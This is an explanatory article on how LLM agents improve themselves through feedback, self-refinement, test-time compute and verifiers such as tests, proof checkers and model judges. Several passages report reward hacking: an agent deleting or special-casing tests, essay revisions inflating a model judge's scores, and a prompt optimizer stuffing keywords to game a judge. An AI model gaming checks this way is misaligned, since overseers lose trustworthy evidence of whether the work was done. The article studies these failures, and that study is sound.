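# How LLM agents improve themselves: feedback, test-time compute and long-horizon evaluation

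## How a language-model agent works and what can be improved

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given piece of text. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result as text and chooses the next action. People use agents to repair software, operate websites and research questions. A hard task can take hundreds of rounds.

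Agents can also get better at this work without a programmer rewriting them. An agent may correct a draft after an error message, keep a note for the next task, write itself a new tool, or produce records that its model then trains on. These are all forms of self-improvement, in which an agent uses its own experience to change its answer, memory, code or weights and performs better as a result. Each form needs feedback, meaning any information about the quality of an attempt, such as an error message or a written critique.

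### From text to action

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer, its position in the model's fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary. The model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The likelihoods depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The context window is the limit on how much text a single call can contain, counting both input and output.

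A model only produces text, so it needs tool calls to act. The software around the model lists each available tool's name, function and arguments in the input. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the tool for running commands takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. When the model's output includes a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

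Codex sends the whole conversation with every call, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, and all earlier requests and results. The input grows at each step, so the total data sent over a task grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The provider can reuse earlier computation if the new input begins with exactly the old one, which keeps the total computation closer to proportional to the number of steps. The context window is a harder limit. Bolin explains that once the conversation passes a set length, Codex continues from a shorter version of it, a process called compaction.

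The loop took its familiar form in 2022. Until then, researchers had mostly studied written step-by-step reasoning and the choice of actions separately. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) had one model alternate between them, in a sequence of thought, action and observation. At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t$ of everything it has observed and done so far, and draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought is an element of $\mathcal{L}$ that only extends the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t)$, without affecting the outside world or returning an observation. A written plan, or a remark on what a result means, can still change what the agent does next, because the next action depends on the context.

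Yao and colleagues produced this behaviour by adding a few worked examples to a model's prompt, without changing its weights. Later agents kept the three elements but not necessarily their order. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, labels the logs of one of its coding agents in the same way but lets the model decide how to move from step to step.

### A bug report, step by step

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a very short example in which an agent opens a file, corrects a comparison and runs the tests. A similar invented example that includes a failure shows more of the agent's loop.

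Suppose an online shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and a user reports being charged for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros. The agent receives the report, a copy of the shop's code and tools for editing files and running commands. The model first outputs a thought (the fault is probably in the shipping calculation) and a request to open `shipping.py`. The tool returns the file's text, which contains the condition `total > 50`. The model writes that this condition excludes 50 itself and requests a change to `total >= 50`. Then it runs the tests.

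One test fails because the checkout page now charges nothing, but the invoice for the same order still adds 4.95 euros. The model now has the failure message in its context and searches the code for other copies of the condition. It finds one in `invoice.py`, changes it too and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The loop ends when the model writes a short message about what it changed and makes no further tool call. The full record of thoughts, actions and results is called the trajectory.

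The tests here are a verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a piece of work. They were useful partly because the error message pointed to the invoice instead of only reporting a failure. But an agent does not always have access to the tests that matter. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, a fix counts only if it makes the previously failing tests pass and breaks none of the others, and the agent cannot see the tests that decide this. Anthropic reports that its agent often submitted fixes as finished that then failed these hidden tests. Some of these fixes patched a symptom when the code needed a deeper change. Others solved the problem, but not in a way the original project's tests would accept. If the shop's invoice test had been hidden, the agent would have stopped after its first edit, with every visible test passing and the invoice still wrong.

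### Weights and scaffold

The model chose the steps in this repair, but it relied on instructions, an editor, a command tool and loop code that somebody had built. Together these are called the scaffold, though some writers prefer "harness". Anthropic notes that the same model can perform quite differently in different scaffolds. For example, its model sometimes got file paths wrong after moving to another folder, so the engineers made the editing tool require full paths.

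Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, accordingly write an agent at time $t$ as a pair:

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts $p_t$, memory $m_t$, tools $\mathcal{T}_t$ and control logic $g_t$, such as rules about what the agent may do and when. In the shop example, $p_t$ might include an instruction to run the tests before finishing, $\mathcal{T}_t$ contains the editor and the command tool, and $m_t$ may well be empty. A temporary state $X_t$ holds the plans and results of the current task. It influences every action, but the agent normally discards it when the task ends.

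Self-improvement is then an update to the pair:

$$A_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(A_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t,\ \mathcal{C}_t)\big).$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{E}$ runs the agent, with its current behaviour $\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t}$, on a set of tasks $\mathcal{C}_t$ and collects the resulting trajectories, test results, critiques and perhaps proposed edits to the scaffold. $\mathcal{U}$ uses these to produce new weights or a new scaffold. It takes every version so far, $A_{1:t}$, as input so that it can go back to an old one if a change makes things worse. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea more simply as $f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$, where $f$ takes an agent system $\Pi$, a trajectory $\tau$ and feedback $r$ and returns a changed agent system $\Pi'$.

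These definitions use "self" in a weak sense. The signal must come from the agent's own runs, but the update rule can be an ordinary training program that people wrote. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) also allows outside verifiers and teacher models, provided the loop runs without people continually correcting it.

### What remains after the task

The surveys disagree about whether the agent in the shop example improved itself. Ren and colleagues would say it did not, because only its temporary state changed, and Gao and colleagues also require an update to have a lasting effect on behaviour. Yang and colleagues count refining an answer while the model is in use as self-improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes both but distinguishes learning that changes stored state from extra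 computation that typically leaves nothing behind. The surveys seem to disagree mostly about what to call self-improvement. The same failed invoice test can prompt a second edit or a permanent note, and the practical difference is that the agent still has the note when it starts its next task.

An agent can improve its current attempt without changing anything that carries over to the next task. It reads the failure, fixes the invoice and stops. The answer is better, but tomorrow the agent starts from the same weights and scaffold, and it may again overlook a second copy of a rule. The agent can still use more test-time compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Serial scaling uses more of it on one longer trajectory, for instance by letting the agent search and test further before it stops. Parallel scaling uses it on several independent trajectories, such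 as ten separate repairs of the same bug. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k such attempts is correct.

After the repair, the agent could add a note to a file it reads at the start of every task that the shipping rule is in both `shipping.py` and `invoice.py`, so both need changing. Or it could add a more general instruction to its own prompt to look for copies after changing any condition. Neither changes the model's weights, and a person can read the note and delete it. But the note will be wrong if the agent drew the wrong conclusion, and if a programmer later merges the two files, it will mislead every run until somebody removes it.

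*Tools and code.* Here the agent writes a small script that lists every other place where an edited condition occurs, and adds the script to its tools. It might also change the control code so that the loop cannot end before the full test suite has run, since the model may not follow a written instruction to run the tests. Self-modifying agents take this approach furthest by editing the program that runs them.

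The trajectory can also be used to train the model's weights. If training makes the model more likely to look for copies of a condition it has just changed, that habit may carry over to code unrelated to shops. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more expensive, but stable and useful across many tasks, and scaffold updates as quick, easier to reverse and more tied to their context. Developers can't delete a habit from the weights as they would delete a line from a file, though they can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Training on new material can also damage the model's existing abilities.

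### Learning from checked rewards

Much of the training that changes the weights is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at many tasks, each attempt receives a score, the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less so. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences. It may also come from a program that simply checks the result, and for this variant *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The objective is

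$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\Big[\, v(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

For a task $x$, the model produces a response $y$, which the checker scores as $v(x,y)$. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalize that movement. In the shop example, $x$ would be the bug report with the code, $y$ would be the agent's side of the trajectory, and $v$ could be 1 if all tests pass and 0 if not.

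Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can often check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, gives the two standard examples. The model puts its final answer to a mathematical problem in a fixed format so that a rule can check it, and its code runs against test cases prepared in advance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that such checks take very little compute and return the same score every time. No comparable program can determine whether advice is helpful, so developers mostly use learned reward models for that.

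Any score is open to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The shop's agent could delete the invoice test, or write code that waives shipping only for the order in the test. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Checking answers with a program avoids rewarding them for looking good, but reward hacking is still possible. A test suite tries only a fraction of the possible inputs, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) stresses, and a model can learn to pass it while remaining wrong on the rest. A formal proof that code meets its specification covers every input, but somebody has to supply the specification and usually a good deal of supporting annotation.

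### Proving a change or testing it

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an older, proof-based design for self-improvement, in which a program can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, initial code, environment and utility function, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards. A proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof. The program makes a rewrite only if the proof shows that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes the option to keep searching for something better, so a rewrite that meets this condition is also better than waiting.

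The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms. The machine must also ignore every improvement that it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber connects the limit set by the axioms to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an LLM agent are beneficial, so the self-modifying agent in their paper, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tries its changes out on programming tasks instead. They give the example of a new testing tool, which may help in one setup and confuse the model in another, depending on how the model was trained. Even a script proven to find every copy of a condition could make the shop agent worse, for example by filling the context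 window with long output. Today's agents therefore run a set of tasks with and without the script and compare the results, which are stronger evidence about tasks like those in the set than about any others.

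## Revising an answer in response to feedback

An agent revises its work within a single task by writing a draft, receiving a critique and writing a new version with both in its context. The cycle repeats until a critique lists no faults or the agent reaches a limit on rounds. In the shop example, the failed invoice test was the critique and the second edit was the revision.

Feedback on an answer can come from the model itself, which rereads and critiques its draft without new outside information. It can also come from a tool that returns an error message, a search result or the output of a program. A third kind, oracle feedback, correctly indicates whether the answer is right, usually because an experimenter has compared it with an answer key, which benchmarks have but unsolved problems do not.

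### Self-Refine, Reflexion and CRITIC

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model as writer, critic and editor, with a different prompt for each job. Given a task $x$, the model $\mathcal{M}$ writes a draft $y_0$. In each round $t$ it then writes feedback and a revision:

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t).$$

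The sign $\|$ joins pieces of text, and $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$ are the prompts for criticizing and revising. The model revises for up to four rounds, each time with all its earlier drafts and feedback as input. The prompts call for feedback that identifies a specific fault and proposes a change. For a function that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one, the feedback was that the loop was slow and the formula $n(n+1)/2$ would be better, and the next version used the formula.

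Revising answers in response to feedback raised GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematical answers was that everything looked good. The gain in mathematics exceeded 5% when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

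In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent attempts the whole task again. An actor makes an attempt, an evaluator scores the trajectory, and a further model call uses the trajectory and score to write a reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads the last few reflections, usually one to three, before its next attempt at the same task. In one text-based household game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. It then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and on the second attempt it went straight to the right desk. The evaluator in this experiment could be a simple rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

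On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Reflexion's evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. This is oracle feedback, though *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) lists Reflexion under internal feedback.

For programming, the model wrote and ran up to six of its own tests. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Wrong programs passed the model's own tests much more often on MBPP than on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The plain model solved 60% and the full method solved 68%. With reflection but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the model had no test results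 to show that a program was already right and kept editing it. The score was 60% with tests but no reflection.

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, added a tool to the critique step. The model answers a question and writes a search query to check its answer. It receives up to 400 characters from the top Google result, criticizes the answer in the light of them and revises, up to three times. For mathematics, it writes a program and reads what the interpreter returns. The experiments also included a version with no tool and one that revised only the answers known to be wrong, which makes it possible to compare all three sources of critique on the same tasks. These are ChatGPT's scores, in percent:

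| Task | First answer | Own critique | Critique with tool | With tool, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA (several articles) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |

On HotpotQA, nearly all of the gain came from the search engine. On GSM8K, most of the gain came from the model's own critique, but an older model, text-davinci-003, lost 1.8 points there without the interpreter. Scores in the last column are higher throughout because the procedure revises only wrong answers, which requires the answer key.

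### Correcting reasoning without outside information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can correct their answers without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 questions, so its first drop amounts to eight fewer correct answers, but no model improved on any benchmark. Rewording the request for a review did not help either.

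Huang and colleagues then used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%, whereas two rounds without the key had lowered it to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy reached 89.7%. Learning that an answer is wrong is especially useful on a multiple-choice question because fewer options remain. Reflexion's improvement on HotpotQA depended on the answer key in the same way, as did an earlier method's gains of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA.

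Some of Self-Refine's gains came from feedback that made up for an unclear first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The instruction to use all of them was unclear in the first prompt, but the feedback step identified any that were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a clear instruction to use every word in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% without revision, and revising those answers lowered the share to 75.1%. The researchers also compared debate with majority voting, using nine responses for each. On GSM8K, three copies of a model that debated their answers scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among independent responses scored 88.2%.

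### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a share $a$ of the first answers is right. Revision spoils a share $b$ of these and repairs a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

Suppose a model has initial accuracy $a$, and revision makes a right answer wrong with probability $b = 0.1$ and a wrong answer right with probability $f = 0.2$. An initial accuracy of 0.8 falls to $0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76$, while an initial accuracy of 0.4 rises to $0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48$. Revision helps only when $a$ is below $f/(b+f)$, here two thirds, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

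If oracle feedback stops the model from revising right answers, then $b$, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, is zero and accuracy cannot fall. A tool can lower $b$ and also raise the share of wrong answers that get corrected, since a failed test helps the model locate the error and a passed test gives it a reason to keep its answer.

In practice $b$ and $f$ vary with the model and the task, and the errors of a strong model may be harder to repair than those of a weak one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It reports that a DeepSeek model with 94.0% accuracy on school mathematics repaired 5 of its 30 errors without hints, while a Claude model with 70.4% accuracy repaired 43 of 148. Thirty errors are too few to be sure of the difference. The experiment also gave the models only their wrong answers, so it measured $f$ but not $b$.

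### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well models revise their own answers on MATH, a set of competition problems. Before it was trained to self-correct, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones when asked to review them, and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

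Training models on examples of successful corrections made little difference. Some of the trained models hardly changed their answers. Others learned to correct the mistakes in the training examples but not the different mistakes they made after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem, since a model can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

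The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, therefore has two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This forces the model to learn how to revise. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

$$\alpha\,[\,r(y_2) - r(y_1)\,].$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The bonus is $\alpha$ when a revision corrects a wrong answer, $-\alpha$ when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 when correctness doesn't change.

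After training, the first answers were right 60.0% of the time and the second answers 64.4%. When revising, the model now changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers. If those shares stayed fixed, revision would improve accuracy as long as fewer than about 86% of first answers were right, compared with 24% before training. Without the bonus, the gain from revision shrank from 4.4 to 2.6 points. SCoRe needs an answer key during training but not afterwards, and Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision.

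### Models that check themselves unprompted

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out long reasoning before they answer and do much of their correcting there. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that these models often stop to question an earlier step when nothing has visibly gone wrong, which ordinary models rarely do. Some of the steps they question are correct.

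Researchers can test whether a model corrects its own errors by inserting an error into its reasoning and letting it continue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), R1 was the only model whose performance did not drop meaningfully. The others lost 61.6 percentage points on average when the error was inserted into their own reasoning, though all of them sometimes recovered.

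Models do not always show their corrections in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into solutions to school mathematics problems. Smaller versions of R1 gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, explicitly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases.

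Asking such models to review their work again has had mixed results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found only marginal gains from adding correction steps to models that already check their work. In *RefineBench* (2025), R1 checked itself often on the first turn but much less on later ones, where it kept fixing only what it had fixed on the first turn. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, recognized flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when it came from another model but only 17.3% of the time when it was its own.

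Newer models still change many right answers to wrong ones when they review their work. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests judgment at turning points in automated research projects. Five models could reread the project and change their answers, without feedback on whether they were right. The first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302, raising mean accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. A second review lowered it to 42.3%. In one case, Opus initially chose to use a larger model, then switched to the correct plan on its first review after identifying the scoring program as a possible problem. On its second review, it switched back based on an assumption that the project's code contradicted.

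*SIRIS* (2026) asked 13 models whether research recommendations still held despite errors in the simulator behind them. When reviewing its answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and made 10 new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new ones, a net gain of only two. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring valid recommendations they had first rejected.

Some reported gains may not come from better reasoning. If a grading program cannot find the answer in a badly formatted first response but can find it in the second, the score rises even though the answer is the same. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated formatting effects from reasoning gains, mostly in models of up to 12 billion weights, and most of the large gains disappeared. The smaller models changed their answers but could not reliably select which changes to keep, while the larger ones made too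 few useful changes. Unless the grading ruled out formatting effects, the same doubt applies to results such as that in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), where revision raised Phi-4-reasoning's score from 74.00% to 78.32% on questions about inferring causes from correlations.

### Test-time Recursive Thinking

Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, report much larger gains "without external feedback". Their method works on one problem for many rounds, each with the same steps:

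1. The model writes one or more solutions, following a different strategy for each. It devises the strategies itself and might try dynamic programming in one solution and a greedy algorithm in another.
2. It selects the best solution so far.
3. It compares the other solutions with the best one and adds what went wrong to a short list of things to avoid, which it reads in the next round.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, two open-weight models scored 100% by majority vote over 64 rounds. A majority vote over 64 independent attempts scored 96.7% and 93.3%, so the models gained one and two problems respectively. The improvement was more substantial in programming. On 203 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, eight rounds of two attempts raised OpenAI's o4-mini from 63.5% to 73.9% and its o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. A rival method that repeatedly combines candidate solutions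 reached 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3.

The mathematical version has no tool to check the work. It relies on each problem having a single right answer, so good attempts should agree while wrong ones vary, and the model keeps a list of the answers it has already rejected. For programming, the model writes its own tests and software runs every candidate against them. These tests accounted for 7.4 of o4-mini's 10.4 points. Zhuang and colleagues say there is no external feedback, meaning that the model is not given the official tests or their results. But running a program gives the model information that it could not get by rereading the code, so this is feedback from a tool. The feedback still depends partly on the model's judgment, because the model writes the expected results into the tests. In one problem, its solutions from the first four rounds did well on its own tests but failed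 the official ones, because they all missed the same way of reducing the cost, which the model found in the fifth round.

The method also makes some correct answers wrong. By the eighth round, o4-mini had kept 46% of the problems solved, newly solved 28%, lost 15% that the baseline had solved, and never solved 11%. In the formula's terms, $f$ is about 0.72, but $b$ is about 0.25, which is not much better than Gemini 1.5 Flash before its training. The newly solved problems include 36 that the baseline had failed in ten independent attempts. The method uses a lot of extra computation, with 16 solutions and eight rounds of reflection per problem, in addition to the tests.

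### Writing for the critic

When no program can check the work, the critic is often another call to the same model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied this setup with 23 college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three people also graded each version by the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

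The judge's scores climbed well above the human ones, and human scores fell in the last round. This is reward hacking without any change to the model's weights. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A fresh copy of the judge that had not seen the earlier drafts and comments stayed close to the human graders, so the model could judge an essay reasonably well outside the loop. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

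Later work has found similar behaviour in loops that revise prompts instead of essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that identified keywords that raised a model judge's scores, then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of them. The scores went up even though the passage added nothing to the explanations. The essay experiment, by contrast, compared the judge with human graders throughout. In another loop, runs that exploited the test set-up had a reported score of 47 out of 47, but the same instructions scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools.

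Developers can detect the problem by keeping a check outside the feedback loop. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which studies models trained to satisfy a judge, compares final answers with an answer key that never enters a prompt or the training signal. If the judge accepts a growing share of answers while the share that match the key stays the same, the model is only getting better at persuading the judge.

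## Checking work: tests, proofs and model graders

Solving a Sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Many other tasks are also quicker to check than to do, so an agent can make several attempts and keep one that a verifier accepts. This works only if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and verifiers differ greatly in how well they do this.

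### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's answers improve when a verifier filters them. Let $J(G)$ be the average quality of the answers from a generator $G$, which is simply its accuracy if answers are either right or wrong. A verifier $V$, which may be the same model, gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_V$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The generation-verification gap is the quality of the reweighted answers minus the quality of the original ones:

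$$\mathrm{gap}(G,V) = J\big(G[w(\hat{u}_V)]\big) - J(G).$$

If 30% of a model's answers to a question are right, and 45% of the answers it accepts when checking them are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often. A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question.

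In experiments by Song and colleagues, models wrote 128 answers to each question and graded each answer once. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, solved 8.8% of 288 small Sudoku puzzles, and filtering its own answers raised this to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. Checking a grid is easier than filling it in, but it still takes some reasoning. Many of the models that failed here could improve their answers to school mathematics, so the researchers suspect that most models had seen mathematical solutions being checked in their training data, but not Sudokus.

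No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point on trivia questions, including the largest, which answered 41.5% correctly. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question usually can't recognize the right answer either. A search engine can supply the missing knowledge, as it did in the CRITIC experiments.

The gap grew when a stronger verifier checked the same generator, and shrank when the same verifier checked a stronger generator, because the stronger generator's mistakes were harder to spot. A verifier that works well for one agent may therefore be too weak for its successor. The models tested were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and were much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

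### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It reports whether each test passed, usually with an error message for each failure, and is often fast enough to run after every edit. It provides no evidence about inputs it doesn't include.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests on extended versions with many more tests, and found that some failed. One program, meant to pick the positive numbers out of a list, also converted fractions to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another could not handle an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs. The programs that failed the extended tests also followed naming and commenting instructions less often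 than correct ones.

Tests can reject good work too. Some HumanEval problems don't specify what a program should do with an unusual input, so a program may raise an error where the test expects an empty list.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker, such as Lean, reads a statement and a proof in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Otherwise it returns an error, which the agent can use in its next attempt. For software, the statement is a specification, for example that shipping is free on orders of 50 euros or more, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every possible order.

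The statement being proved can still be wrong. If a shop offers free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, but the programmer specifies orders *above* 50 euros, the checker will accept a proof that code charging shipping on a 50-euro order is correct. A specification can also leave something out. If it requires only that a sorting function return a list in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it.

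Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracle verifiers, because an accepted proof establishes its statement. They class tests and model judges as imperfect verifiers. Running a proof checker usually takes little effort compared with writing the specification and the proof.

### Reward models

Most tasks have neither a test suite nor a formal statement, so developers often rely on reward models trained on human judgements. An outcome reward model takes the task and the finished answer as input and gives a single score. A process reward model scores each step of the solution.

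One way to combine step scores is to multiply them. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the solution scores about 0.24, and the third step is the obvious place to look for an error. An outcome score would not locate the error and might be high if two mistakes cancelled out. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that step scoring assumes the work divides into meaningful steps. A mathematical derivation usually does, but an agent's search through a large program may not.

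Reward models are quick to run, but human marking is expensive, and people may be unable to mark work beyond their own ability. A score without an explanation also makes mistakes hard to find.

### Judges that write critiques or run tools

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to assess a piece of work. It can give a verdict straight away or write a critique first. Song and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics. In the direct version, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". Using this score sometimes failed to improve results or made them worse, even for models with 8 to 32 billion weights. When models wrote out their reasoning before scoring, all the medium-sized and large ones improved their results. However, every model's most common score was 10 on a scale of 1 to 10.

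Developers often give a judge a rubric, especially for grading reports. Shan and Shao describe a trade-off between yes-or-no checklists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are more detailed but hard to turn into a score.

A judge that only reads code may miss a fault that appears when the program runs. Some judges are therefore agents that open files, run code or look up sources before they score. In the shop example, the judge could place an order for exactly 50 euros and read the invoice. Checking this way may take as much compute as the original repair, and the judge will still miss faults that its checks don't cover. It may also accept as true a false comment that the first agent left in the code.

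### The limit set by false acceptances

Suppose an agent keeps drawing new answers to a task until the verifier accepts one. Each answer is right with probability $p$. The verifier accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. A draw produces an accepted right answer with probability $pt$ and an accepted wrong answer with probability $(1-p)f$. Otherwise, the agent draws again with the same chances as before. The answer it finally accepts is therefore right with probability

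$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The formula does not include the number of draws. More draws make the agent more likely to find an answer the verifier accepts, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right.

The following table gives the accuracy of accepted answers when the verifier accepts every right answer ($t=1$):

| Solve rate $p$ | $f = 0.1$ | $f = 0.01$ | $f = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
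| 0.2 | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.02 | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.002 | 2% | 17% | 67% |

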